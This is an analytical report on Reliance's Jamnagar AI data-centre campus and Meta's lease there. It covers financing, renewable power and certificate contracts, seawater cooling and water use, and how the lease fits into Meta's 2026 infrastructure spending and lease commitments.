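For now, Reliance will probably be the main user of its own halls. It already uses AI to manage Jio's network, plan stock in its shops and produce television in several languages. Its joint venture with Meta is another likely user, since Reliance has promised to host the venture's AI tools in India.

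### How Reliance expects to make money

Reliance has two data-centre businesses at Jamnagar. It leases a data centre to Meta and sells it electricity and network connections. In its own halls, Reliance buys the GPUs and has to find customers for them.

The landlord business is safer but small by Reliance's standards. Tech Times puts the cost of Meta's building at $2bn to $4bn, without citing a source, and the earlier estimate of $2.0bn is at the bottom of that range. At an assumed annual rent of 10% of $2.0bn, Reliance would receive $200m a year, equal to less than 1% of the group's $21.9bn in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) in the year to March 2026.

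Reliance could also profit from supplying Meta's electricity. It expects the Kutch project to become one of the world's cheapest sources of round-the-clock renewable power. Reliance would keep any difference between what Meta pays and what the power costs to generate, but there may be no margin if Meta pays only that cost.

Reliance could gain or lose more from its own data halls. At Epoch AI's rates, a 120MW phase with servers would cost about $4.6bn, including $3.1bn for equipment that Reliance might have to replace in about five years.

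To pay for it, Reliance plans to sell AI to consumers, businesses and governments. The products announced in June include assistants for shopkeepers, students and farmers, a healthcare service, and an assistant that joins a phone call when a customer says "Hey Jio", then takes notes or books a taxi. Reliance intends to offer its AI services in 22 Indian languages.

Jio gives Reliance an unusually cheap way to reach customers. At the end of September 2026, Jio had 542 million subscribers, who paid an average of 218.8 rupees a month. If AI features raised that average by 10 rupees a month, Jio would take in another 65bn rupees a year, or about $690m at the exchange rate Reliance used for its annual results. That would be a good return on 44MW of computing, which would cost about $1.7bn at Epoch AI's rates, though Reliance would still have to pay for power and staff.

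It is far from certain that customers will pay. Reliance has promised to make AI "dramatically more affordable" by 2030, as Jio did with mobile data, and it already gives many of its customers Google's AI free. Reliance will find it harder to charge for an assistant of its own while a free one from Google is on the same phone. Businesses may be a better market, especially those that want to keep their data in India.

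### Paying for the campus

Reliance has not announced a separate loan or outside investor for Jamnagar. It can probably afford the phases announced so far from its own cash and ordinary borrowing. At Epoch AI's cost rates, building 164MW of Reliance's own capacity with servers, and Meta's data centre without them, would cost about $8.2bn, or 7% of the February pledge.

The group's finances were strong in October. Quarterly EBITDA reached a record 624bn rupees, up 24% from a year earlier, mainly because disruption to oil supplies had raised refining profits. Srikanth gave a debt ratio of about 0.47, apparently net debt divided by four times that quarter's EBITDA. Jio also needs less investment now that it has largely finished building its 5G network.

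To spend the full $110bn, Reliance would have to roughly double its total capital spending for seven years, cut spending elsewhere or bring in partners. Srikanth described the group's capital spending as "almost flat" over recent quarters, so eight months after the summit the pledge had not visibly increased it. Much of the cost of an AI data centre comes near the end of construction, when the GPUs arrive, but flat spending still suggests that Reliance is starting slowly.

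### Doubts about pace and demand

Salgaonkar asked the only question about data centres at the October meeting, and he had to repeat it because the first answer covered only shops. The other analysts asked about oil refining, petrochemicals, retail and solar factories. Investors don't yet seem to regard Jamnagar as a large part of Reliance's value or a large risk.

Knight Frank expects growth across India's data-centre industry to depend on execution, including reliable power, transmission lines and permits. Reliance controls more of these than most developers do, but because it controls its power supply, a delay in its energy business can also delay its data centres. Ambani admitted in June that building the group's clean-energy business had been "harder and more complex than any roadmap could fully anticipate", but Suri told analysts in October that the solar and battery factories were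 "well on target".

Demand is harder to judge. Outlook Business reports that India's data-centre capacity could grow from 1.4GW to around 10GW as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several Indian groups invest over the next five to seven years. Filling a three-gigawatt campus would mean attracting almost a third of that total to one city. Reliance argues that the shortage and high price of computing are holding back AI in India, and that use will grow once computing becomes affordable. Jio's history supports this up to a point, since Indians began using far more mobile data when it became cheap. But Jio's customers already wanted to watch videos and send messages, and it is less clear how much they want an AI assistant.

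Building in phases limits Reliance's losses if it has overestimated demand, because it can see how much of the first 44MW it sells before buying chips for another 120MW. Meta will owe rent on its building regardless of how Reliance's own AI products perform.

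## Electricity and cooling water for the Jamnagar site

Reliance is responsible for supplying Meta's building with renewable power. On the day the companies announced the lease, Meta also announced contracts covering 925MW of new solar and wind projects elsewhere in India. These projects almost certainly supply no electricity to Jamnagar, but some coverage conflated the two announcements. TNW wrote that Meta had signed the contracts "to power the buildout cleanly" and asked whether they would keep pace with demand.

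### The CleanMax and Fourth Partner contracts

CleanMax, an Indian company that builds renewable power plants for business customers, will develop and run 837MW of solar and wind projects in Rajasthan and Karnataka. Fourth Partner Energy, a similar company, will own and run 88MW in Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh. None of the projects is in Gujarat, the state where Jamnagar is located.

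Meta is buying all of the projects' "environmental attributes", according to CleanMax (2026) and Fourth Partner Energy. An environmental attribute is the right to claim that a unit of electricity came from a renewable source. KNN India describes them as "effectively the renewable energy certificates". A generator can sell its electricity to one customer and the certificates to another, in which case the customer that gets only the electricity can't call it renewable.

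Neither supplier mentions selling Meta any electricity, and Argus Media's *Meta, CleanMax partner on 900MW renewables in India* (2026) also describes a purchase of environmental attributes. Fourth Partner Energy writes that the deal involved "more than 30 power purchase agreements", which are long-term contracts to buy electricity, or the environmental credit for it, from a named generator. Meta would be unlikely to need that many for 88MW, so other businesses are probably buying the power.

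Data-centre companies in India can also buy the electricity. Equinix, an American data-centre landlord, has a power purchase agreement with CleanMax for a "group captive" solar project, in which the customers own part of the plant and use most of its output (Equinix, 2025). Meta has not announced a similar arrangement for Jamnagar.

Certificates can still help get a plant built. Fourth Partner Energy argues that Meta's contract creates new capacity because Meta signed before the projects were running, whereas many companies buy certificates from existing plants. The timing supports that argument but doesn't show that the plants depended on Meta. If 30 other contracts already cover the electricity, the certificates may be a small part of the income, and the plants might have gone ahead anyway. Neither supplier has published the price of the certificates.

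Meta describes the contracts as separate from the lease and says they will help address its "value chain emissions" in the region. These emissions come from suppliers and customers rather than from Meta's own operations and the electricity it buys. Meta also connects the contracts to its growing infrastructure in India, so it could set some of the certificates against Jamnagar's consumption in its environmental accounts, though this would not change where the site's electricity comes from.

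### Reliance's solar and battery project in Kutch

Reliance hasn't named the power plant that will supply Meta's building. It plans to run its own AI halls at Jamnagar on solar power from Kutch, so Meta's power will probably come from there too.

The project covers 550,000 acres, or about 2,200 square kilometres, and combines solar panels with batteries. Once complete, it should generate over 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 3% of India's electricity requirement, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). The Pioneer's *First Reliance solar modules roll out from Gujarat* reports a larger goal of meeting nearly 10% of India's demand over the next decade. If 168MW is the site's total power, Meta's building would use at most 1.47TWh a year, less than 4% of the 40TWh.

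Reliance is making much of the equipment itself. In October 2025 it had four lines assembling solar panels and was about to start its first solar cell line, according to Reliance Industries' *RIL Analyst Meeting 2Q FY26* (2025). By June 2026 both the panel and cell lines were running and had produced nearly a gigawatt of panels. The factories are meant to reach 20GW a year. Reliance expected to open the first phase of its battery factory, with an annual capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh), by the end of 2026, and all the factory's equipment was already on site.

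The power project has moved more slowly than its managers hoped. In October 2025, Sriram Ramakrishnan, who runs the battery business, said that Reliance would begin generating round-the-clock renewable power "from next year", according to Outlook Money. Outlook Business' *Reliance to Begin Solar Power Generation from Kutch Project in H1 FY27* put the start between April and September 2026. In May 2026, Angel One's *Reliance's Battery Giga-Factory Nears Commissioning, Production Ramp-Up Expected in H2 2026* put it only within the financial year ending in March 2027. By October 2026, Reliance expected the transmission connection in the first quarter of 2027.

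A delay of a few months wouldn't matter much to Meta, whose building is due in June 2028, but competition for the power could matter more. Angel One reports that Reliance wants the Kutch electricity for its own operations and to make green fuels, such as hydrogen and ammonia produced with renewable power. Reliance has a $3bn contract to supply green ammonia to Samsung C&T, a South Korean trading and construction company. The Pioneer reports that deliveries will begin in the second half of the financial year 2029 (October 2028 to March 2029). The ammonia plant will therefore need large amounts of power around the time Meta is filling its halls.

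### How the power would reach Jamnagar

Kutch and Jamnagar lie on opposite sides of the Gulf of Kutch, so an overland power line has to go round the head of the gulf. Reliance is building a dedicated one and told shareholders in June 2026 that it had awarded the construction contracts.

Without its own line, Reliance would have to use India's open-access rules, which let large consumers buy electricity from a distant generator and have it delivered over the public grid. Under national rules from 2022, a consumer with demand of at least 100kW can buy renewable power this way. The consumer pays for using the grid and for the electricity lost on the way, and usually also pays the local utility a surcharge to replace lost income that helps keep household bills low.

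Open access also allows "banking", in which a solar plant sends its surplus into the grid by day and the customer takes the same amount back later, normally within the month and for a fee. All of this electricity is counted as solar, but what the customer uses at night comes from whatever plants are running at the time, which in India are mostly coal-fired.

Companies that generate their own power don't pay the surcharge if they own at least 26% of the plant and use at least 51% of its output. Reliance could easily meet that test for its own data halls. It is less clear whether Meta's building would qualify, because Meta will pay for the energy but, as far as anyone knows, won't own any of the plant. A regulator could treat the arrangement as Reliance using its own power to run a service, or as Reliance selling electricity to Meta. The companies haven't said which they intend.

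The public grid in the area is also expanding, but mainly to carry power out. Business Standard's *Power Grid wins bid for transmission project in Gujarat* (2026) reports that the state-controlled grid company will connect 5,500MW of renewable projects at Jam Khambhaliya, south-west of Jamnagar, and 1,000MW at Jamnagar itself. Another 7,500MW is planned around Lakadia in Kutch. The Pioneer's *RECPDCL hands over two SPVs of Inter State Transmission projects to bidders* (2026) describes new lines from there towards Ahmedabad and other parts of Gujarat, and another towards Nashik in Maharashtra.

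Developers took over the Lakadia and Nashik projects on 12 October 2026 and have 36 months, until October 2029, to finish them. That deadline is 16 months after Reliance has promised to deliver Meta's building. The local grid's main problem seems to be a shortage of lines to carry renewable power away, so a large new consumer nearby could help during the day. At night, it would add to demand when the solar plants aren't producing.

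### Matching a year's electricity

Meta could most easily call the site renewable through annual matching, which means buying as much renewable energy over a year as the site uses, regardless of when or where it is generated. The number of solar panels needed depends on their capacity factor, which is their actual output as a share of what they would produce at full power all year.

Equinix expects solar panels with a capacity of 26.4 megawatts-peak (MWp), their output in strong test sunlight, to generate 41.4 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is a capacity factor of 17.9%, at which matching 1.47TWh a year would take about 940MWp. Reliance's panels might produce more, because Kutch is sunnier than most of India, though Equinix doesn't say which state its plant is in. Panels that turn to follow the sun also produce more. At an optimistic capacity factor of 25%, Reliance would need about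 670MWp.

Either amount is small compared with what Reliance is planning. By June 2026 it had already made roughly enough panels, and it aims to install 55MWp a day in Kutch at the peak of construction. At that rate, 940MWp would take 17 days, though Reliance has not yet shown that it can build that fast.

If their average capacity factor was above 18.2%, the 925MW of projects from CleanMax and Fourth Partner would generate more than the 1.47TWh the Jamnagar site could use in a year. Solar plants alone might fall just short of that, but wind turbines have higher capacity factors. If half the capacity was solar at 17.9% and half was wind at an assumed 30%, the projects would generate about 1.94TWh a year, almost a third more than the site could use.

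Meta could then hold certificates for more renewable energy than the Jamnagar site consumed, while other companies used the electricity in other states. The site would still need its own supply every hour of the year.

### Supplying the site at night

Hourly matching is a stricter test that requires renewable generation on the same grid to meet a site's consumption in the same hour. A wind farm as far away as Karnataka could still count, because India has a single national grid. The test is hard to meet because a data centre draws roughly the same power at midnight as at noon.

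If the site draws 168MW around the clock, it uses 4.03GWh a day. If its solar panels produce that much on an average day, and their output rises and falls smoothly over 12 hours of daylight, they would peak at about 530MW, about three times the site's demand. The panels would directly supply only 45% of the site's electricity. The other 55%, about 2.2GWh a day, would have to come from batteries or some other source.

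| What 168MW refers to | Most the site could use in a year | Panels at 17.9% | Panels at 25% | Energy from storage each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1.47TWh | 940MWp | 670MWp | 2.2GWh |
| IT load, PUE 1.2 | 1.77TWh | 1,130MWp | 810MWp | 2.7GWh |
| IT load, PUE 1.4 | 2.06TWh | 1,310MWp | 940MWp | 3.1GWh |

Batteries lose some of the energy that goes into them. If that loss is 15%, the site would need about a tenth more panels than the table shows.

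A 2.2GWh battery is large but no longer extraordinary. *Serentica Renewables commissions first phase of 1GWh BESS for round-the-clock renewable energy* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports that an Indian developer has opened the first part of a 1GWh battery in Rajasthan. Jamnagar would need more than twice the capacity of that whole project. Reliance's battery factory could make 2.2GWh in about 20 days if it ran at 40GWh a year, and the company aims to install 150MWh a day at peak in Kutch.

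Solar power would be harder to rely on during the monsoon than on an average day, because clouds can cut output for days at a time. If the panels produced half their usual amount, the site would be short by another 2.0GWh that day, and the next day would begin with empty batteries. Storing enough for a cloudy week would be very expensive, since most of the batteries would sit unused for the rest of the year.

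Wind would help, because Gujarat's winds are strongest around the monsoon, when solar output is weakest. If 280MW of turbines ran at a capacity factor of 30%, they would supply half the site's yearly energy. But some nights would still be calm, and Reliance describes the Kutch hub as solar and batteries, without mentioning wind there.

Reliance could handle cloudy days better than a developer building only for Meta, because it could cut hydrogen production to keep the data centre running. The Kutch hub should eventually produce an average of 110GWh a day, and even half of that is more than 13 times what the site needs. Much of the output is meant for making hydrogen, using equipment that can slow down or stop. Reliance would still need enough batteries for the night, and Meta would need a contract giving it priority over hydrogen production.

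Meta and Reliance both say that renewable energy will power the site, but neither has said that it will match the site's electricity use with renewable generation hour by hour. Meta's worldwide goal is to "match" its operations with clean energy. Reliance promises round-the-clock power from Kutch, which is a stronger commitment if it applies to Meta's building. Until the batteries are ready, power at night would have to come from the public grid or from the fossil-fuel plants that serve Reliance's refinery.

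If the grid supplied 55% of 1.47TWh, or 0.81TWh a year, generating that electricity would release about 570,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. This assumes emissions of about 0.7kg per kilowatt-hour, roughly India's average in recent years. Meta could report none of these emissions if it bought enough certificates.

### How desalinated seawater cools a data centre

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat. Meta and Reliance both say that desalinated seawater will cool the Jamnagar site, but they haven't described the equipment. A conventional system would work like this:

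1. Pumps draw in seawater through screens that keep out fish and rubbish.
2. Filters take out the sand, algae and fine particles.
3. Stronger pumps force the water through membranes that hold back the salt, a process called reverse osmosis. A little under half of it comes out fresh.
4. The plant returns the rest to the sea as brine, which is nearly twice as salty as when it came in.
5. The fresh water goes to cooling towers at the data centre.
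6. A separate loop of liquid collects heat from the servers and passes it to the tower water through a heat exchanger, so the two never mix.
7. Some of the tower water evaporates and carries the heat away. The rest goes round again.

The towers also have to drain off a little water constantly, because evaporation leaves behind minerals that would eventually coat the pipes. Desalinated water starts with very few minerals, so the operator can reuse it for longer than river water. Seawater would corrode most cooling equipment, though some coastal data centres run it through specially built heat exchangers.

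"Cooled with desalinated seawater" could also describe a sealed system, in which the operator fills the pipes once and fans blow the heat into the outside air. Such a system would use hardly any water from day to day. But cooling with outside air works poorly in hot weather, so the site would probably need chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Reliance lists water among Jamnagar's advantages, which suggests evaporative cooling for at least part of the year.

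### How much water and energy

Neither Meta nor Reliance has published a figure for the site's water use, but it can be estimated from the heat the site gives off. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a cooling tower evaporates about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour it removes. A site drawing 168MW all day gives off 4.03 million kilowatt-hours of heat. If evaporation removed all of it, the towers would lose about 6 million litres a day. If the towers also drained one litre for every four that evaporated, they would use about 7.5 million litres a day in total.

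That is an upper estimate if the site's total power is 168MW. On cooler days the towers would lose some heat directly to the air and use less water. If 168MW is only the IT load and the PUE is 1.4, water use could reach 10.5 million litres.

Indian planners commonly allow 135 litres per person per day in cities, so 7.5 million litres a day would supply about 55,000 people. That would be a serious demand on rivers or wells in a dry district, but it would be far less serious if the water came from the sea.

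Desalination uses little power compared with the servers. Reverse osmosis typically uses 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre (1,000 litres). For 7,500 cubic metres a day, that is 22 to 30 megawatt-hours, or 0.6% to 0.7% of what the site would use. Evaporative cooling could easily save more electricity than that by reducing the need for chillers.

The figure would change if Reliance used thermal desalination, which boils seawater and collects the steam. This needs less electricity but much more heat. Reliance already desalinates seawater for its Jamnagar refinery and may be able to supply Meta from the same system. If the heat came from burning fuel, producing the cooling water would cause carbon emissions beyond those from the data centre's electricity use.

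### Brine and the local environment

At a recovery rate of 45%, producing 7,500 cubic metres of fresh water a day requires about 16,700 cubic metres of seawater and leaves about 9,200 cubic metres of brine to discharge. Brine is heavier than seawater and tends to sink. Where it collects, it can harm animals and plants on the seabed, and it may also carry traces of the chemicals that keep the membranes clean. Operators usually release it through a row of nozzles where currents are strong, so that it mixes quickly.

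Neither company has said where the brine will be discharged. The location matters because the coast at Jamnagar includes a marine national park with coral reefs and mangroves. The Gulf of Kutch is shallow and already saltier than the open ocean, although its strong tides help to disperse discharges. The 168MW data centre would produce a modest amount of brine compared with a large desalination plant, but a three-gigawatt campus cooled the same way would produce about 18 times as much.

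The main benefit of desalination on land is that the site wouldn't compete with homes and farms for fresh water. Jamnagar gets most of its rain in a few monsoon months, and the region relies partly on water piped from the Narmada river, far to the east. But a desalination plant can break down. A day's supply of 7,500 cubic metres would fill three Olympic swimming pools, so Reliance could store enough on site for a short failure. In a longer one, it might want to use the public supply, possibly during a drought. The companies haven't named a backup.

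A project like this normally needs environmental clearance, which India requires for most buildings with at least 20,000 square metres of floor space. Seawater pipes need a separate approval under the country's coastal rules. The district of Kutch is one of the last homes of the great Indian bustard, a large bird that often flies into overhead cables, so the Supreme Court has restricted new power lines in parts of the bird's habitat. In their June announcements, Meta and Reliance didn't mention clearances for the data centre, the water pipes or the power supply.

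TNW objected more broadly that India's grid and water systems are "under their own strain", but gave no figures. The companies' closest response is their choice of seawater and renewable power, along with Meta's promise to pay the full cost of both. That promise should keep local households from paying the site's bills, but it wouldn't prevent the site from using coal power at night or determine who gets the public water if the desalination plant fails.

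## Meta's 2026 infrastructure spending and the place of leasing in it

Meta expects to spend between $135bn and $145bn on capex in 2026, roughly twice the $72.2bn it spent in 2025. The Jamnagar lease probably adds almost nothing to that figure, because Reliance is paying for the building and Meta is unlikely to buy the servers much before 2028.

### How the capex forecast rose

Meta (2026) published its first forecast for the year in January. It has since raised the bottom of the range three times and the top once.

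| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Midpoint | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $115–135bn | $125bn | More investment in its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in its core business |
| April | $125–145bn | $135bn | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data-centre costs for capacity in later years |
| July | $130–145bn | $137.5bn | None |
| October | $135–145bn | $140bn | None that news reports mention |

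Two-thirds of the increase in the midpoint of the spending range came in April, which Meta attributed mainly to component prices. Some of the extra money therefore covers higher prices rather than more computing. The new range was higher than analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026).

In July Meta said only that it had "narrowed" the range. In October it again raised only the lower end, a change that *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) calls a slight tweak. Companies often narrow a forecast during the year as they learn more about what they have spent.

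Meta's capex was $19.8bn in the first quarter, $31.1bn in the second and $34.9bn in the third, or $85.8bn in all. To reach the bottom of its range, it would have to spend another $49bn by the end of December, 41% more than in the third quarter. To reach the top, it would have to spend $59bn.

Capex is different from total expenses, which Meta's July forecast put at $165bn to $169bn. Total expenses include salaries, electricity, legal charges, computing rented from cloud providers, and depreciation, which spreads the cost of a server over the years that Meta uses it. The full price of a server bought in 2026 counts as capex that year and then gradually as an expense, so adding the two forecasts would count some of the same money twice.

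### The third quarter

Meta reported that its revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6bn in the three months to September, but its costs rose 68% and its operating income fell 37% to $13.0bn. The fall came from a charge of about $9.9bn for a settlement with American states over harm to teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have risen 12% to $22.9bn, Gerut reports. Net profit was $9.86bn, almost 50% below investors' expectations, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

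Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capex, was minus $2.1bn, against $784m in the second quarter and $10.6bn a year earlier. The settlement explains little of that drop because Meta will pay most of it later. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts the largest part at about $12.7bn, payable in annual instalments over ten years. Free cash flow turned negative because capex exceeded cash from operations, which rose slightly from the previous quarter to about $32.8bn.

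Free cash flow will probably be negative again in the fourth quarter. If Meta spends the $49bn needed to reach the bottom of its spending range, its operations would have to bring in 50% more cash than in the third quarter to cover it. Christmas advertising will help, but Meta's revenue forecast of $73bn to $76bn is only 13% to 18% above third-quarter revenue.

Meta can afford a few quarters like this. It held $90.3bn in cash and securities at the end of June, though it had borrowed $24.9bn in the previous three months and $29.9bn in late 2025. It also saved money by not buying back shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $26.2bn on buybacks in 2025.

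Legal costs could still limit Meta's infrastructure spending. On 21 October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25bn penalty, about 18% of its capex for the year, in a privacy case. Meta intends to appeal but has warned that it may have to post a bond or other collateral in the meantime, Rijo reports.

### How Jamnagar will enter the accounts

Meta will record the building, servers and electricity at Jamnagar in different parts of its accounts and at different times. The table assumes that Meta buys the servers.

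| Item | When it appears | Where it appears | Counted as capex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease before handover | From signing until about June 2028 | A note to the accounts | No |
| Rent under an operating lease | After handover | Operating expenses, with a matching debt on the balance sheet | No |
| Rent under a finance lease | After handover | Depreciation and interest, with a matching debt on the balance sheet | Only the part that repays principal |
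| Servers | When Meta pays for them | An asset, then depreciation | Yes |
| Electricity and water | As the site uses them | Operating expenses | No |

An operating lease is more likely, since most of Meta's existing lease debt is of that kind. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in its capex because it sees them as another way of paying for equipment it needs, but it doesn't include payments on operating leases. In the first half of 2026, finance leases accounted for only $1.8bn of its $50.9bn capex, or 3.5%.

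Free cash flow reflects leasing better than capex does, because it falls by the full rent under both operating and finance leases, though only once the rent begins.

On a rough budget, rent would be about a sixth of Meta's annual cost for the site. This assumes that 168MW is the IT load, that rent is $200m a year, and that Meta buys $4.4bn of servers that last five years. Depreciation on the servers would be $880m a year and electricity about $140m, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.2, bringing the total to about $1.2bn. Only the servers would be capex, probably in 2027 and 2028.

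### Leases that have not begun

Meta's latest quarterly filing, for the period to 30 September 2026, lists $355.7bn of leases that have not yet begun. InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says these leases cover data centres and energy infrastructure. The filing also lists $454.5bn of other binding contracts and a conditional promise to buy up to $14.7bn of cloud computing. The three amounts add up to the "$825bn" in the headlines.

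The lease total is ten times what it was 18 months earlier. It was $35.3bn in March 2025, according to OpenCapital, a financial data site. It had reached $104bn, according to Particle News, before rising to $182.9bn at the end of March 2026 and $279.0bn at the end of June. Meta signed another $68bn of leases in July, which would have brought the total to about $347bn, so the total rose by only about $9bn in August and September. Either Meta signed far fewer leases in those two months, or some older leases began and dropped out of the total.

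At $200m a year for 20 years, Jamnagar's rent would come to $4bn, or about 1% of the $355.7bn. If total rent were twice the cost of the building in every lease, as at Jamnagar, the $355.7bn would represent about $178bn of buildings and equipment, more than Meta's capex for all of 2026. The comparison is crude, because the leases run from just over one year to 30 years, but it suggests how much larger Meta's capex would be if it built everything itself.

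Other companies are also leasing data centres. In March, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' future data-centre leases at more than $700bn.

### The Louisiana campus

Meta's biggest site, Hyperion in rural Louisiana, could eventually draw 5GW, about 30 times as much as Jamnagar. Meta holds only 20% of it through a joint venture announced in October 2025, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, hold the other 80% (Meta, 2025). The partners estimated that the buildings, power and cooling would cost about $27bn. At Epoch AI's rates, that would pay for a little over 2GW, so a 5GW campus would cost much more.

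According to Invest24, Meta's share obliges it to provide almost $6bn towards construction, and investors bought bonds to finance the project. S&P rated the bonds A+, a fairly safe grade, and they paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt. The arrangement also gave Meta some cash at the start, apparently the $2.55bn listed as a "Venture distribution" in its accounts for the last quarter of 2025.

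Meta rents the whole campus on leases with a first term of four years and options to extend, so it can leave sooner than it could under an 18-year lease. Such a short commitment would normally worry lenders, so Meta also gave a guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost value, Meta may have to cover part of the loss, up to a limit.

Neither Meta nor Reliance has mentioned a guarantee like this at Jamnagar. Reliance appears to be financing the data centre from its own balance sheet, and its protection probably depends on the length of the lease. Meta has no announced stake in the building, so it would gain nothing if the site became more valuable.

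### El Paso and Indiana

Meta also has a venture with the asset manager BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus at El Paso, Texas. At Epoch AI's rates, the buildings, land and utility works for a site of that size would cost about $12bn, six times as much as Jamnagar's. If Meta leases the campus back and guarantees its value, as in Louisiana, it will carry much of the risk that demand falls short. Without a guarantee, more of that risk would pass to BlackRock's investors.

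Meta is also still building its own data centres. In February 2026 it broke ground on a one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, which will cost more than $10bn, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). Meta expects it to be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. This spending is capex, and Meta will bear the whole loss if it turns out not to need the campus.

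### Buying computing from CoreWeave and others

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computers for AI, agreed in September 2025 to supply Meta with up to about $14.2bn of computing until December 2031. CoreWeave must provide working machines as well as the space for them, and it bears the risk that their chips will be worth little when the contract ends. Meta's payments are an operating expense, so they don't count as its capex even though much of the money pays for GPUs.

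Another contract splits the risk less evenly. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, Meta describes a conditional obligation to buy up to $14.72bn of cloud capacity over five years from an unnamed provider. The amount falls if the provider can sell the capacity to someone else, so Meta is effectively insuring the provider against having idle machines. Meta might pay nothing if demand is strong, but if demand for AI computing collapsed, it would have to buy capacity when it was least likely to want it.

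| Arrangement | Size | Owner of the site | Who bears the risk of weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar | 168MW | Reliance | Meta during the lease, Reliance afterwards |
| Louisiana | Up to 5GW | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta up to the limit of its guarantee, and both partners as owners |
| El Paso | 1GW | Venture with BlackRock | Depends on the lease and any guarantee |
| CoreWeave | Up to about $14.2bn of computing | CoreWeave or its landlords | Meta during the contract, CoreWeave afterwards |
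| Indiana | 1GW | Meta | Meta |

### Leases outside the United States

Meta's filings don't break down its lease commitments by country, so the share outside the United States is unknown. Newspapers have linked Meta to two other sites in India, the Digital Connexion campus in Chennai and Sify's 500MW project at Visakhapatnam, but the company has confirmed neither. A lease at Visakhapatnam would affect Meta's accounts more than the one at Jamnagar.

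### The case for leasing

Leasing the Jamnagar data centre saves Meta about $2.0bn in upfront cash. That is 1.4% of this year's capex, and Meta could easily have paid it. But leasing across dozens of sites saves a significant amount, especially now that Meta's capex exceeds its operating cash flow.

Speed is a weaker reason to lease than it first appears. Reliance has promised 168MW within two years, while Meta expects its much larger Indiana campus to open about two years after breaking ground. Leasing at Jamnagar saves time mostly before construction, because Reliance already had a site and a power project under way. That could easily have saved Meta a year or more, but leasing might have saved very little time in Indiana.

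How flexible a lease is depends on its terms. The Louisiana leases let Meta leave after four years, at a price, and an expansion option at Jamnagar would let it wait to see how much capacity it needs. The 18-to-20-year leases that Meta signed in July are much less flexible. A tenant that no longer wants a building has to find someone to take over the lease or keep paying, whereas an owner can sell it.

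### The case against leasing

The rent covers the landlord's financing costs and profit. Paying $200m a year for 20 years on a $2.0bn building is like borrowing $2.0bn at about 7.75% and owning nothing at the end. Meta can probably borrow for less. The actual rent at Jamnagar may be lower, but Reliance has little reason to accept a lower return than it could earn elsewhere.

Meta also has less control over a leased building. It could immediately start refitting a building it owned for new chips, but at Jamnagar it would probably have to negotiate with Reliance first.

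Leases also make Meta's obligations harder to see. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* argues that investors can't tell from current capex how much future capacity Meta is financing through long commitments. At the end of June, Meta's balance sheet showed $28.7bn of operating-lease debt, about a tenth the size of the $279.0bn in leases that hadn't begun. Meta discloses the larger figure in a note, as a single total, without saying which buildings it covers or how much rent is due each year.

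Meta does give dates for some of its other contracts, and the amount due in 2027 has grown. It was $47.7bn at the end of March. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) puts it at $81.7bn at the end of June and $121.4bn at the end of September, which is more than the cash Meta's operations generated in 2025. The article is AI-generated, so these numbers need some caution, though its March totals for leases and other contracts match Meta's filing. Some of the $121.4bn will pay for servers and count towards 2027 capex, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

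Some of these commitments tie up cash before payments are due. Under one multi-year purchase agreement, Meta had to set aside $5bn that it can't use for anything else until it has met its obligations.

### Investors' worries and Meta's answer

Investors have worried about the spending since at least October 2025, when Meta's shares fell sharply after Mark Zuckerberg warned that 2026 would be even more expensive. He told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). He was warning about the danger of falling behind in AI, and investors could not tell from that how much spending would be too much.

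Meta's shares fell again in July 2026, by 10%, when its free cash flow almost disappeared (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*). Microsoft, Google and Amazon can rent out spare computing capacity to other companies. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it is less clear how its data centres will pay for themselves, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026). Analysts repeatedly asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would start a cloud business, and he hinted that it might but gave few details.

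A cloud business would make the long leases less risky because Meta could sell capacity it didn't need. But customers might be harder to find for a site as remote as Jamnagar.

Zuckerberg had a better answer in October, when he said, "Our investments are paying off." Advertising revenue was growing quickly enough to make that plausible, and the shares rose by more than 5% after the results despite the negative free cash flow. But a company can grow by a quarter and still overspend, and Meta hasn't said how much of the growth came from AI or what return it expects on a new data centre. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst quoted by Gerut, wrote before the results that investors still wanted clarity on that.

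Meta had also promised in July that its operating income for 2026 would exceed the $83.3bn it made in 2025. After nine months it had made $54.6bn, so it needs about $28.7bn in the last quarter, compared with $24.7bn in the same quarter of 2025. The target would have been easy to meet without the teenage mental-health settlement, which came after the promise.

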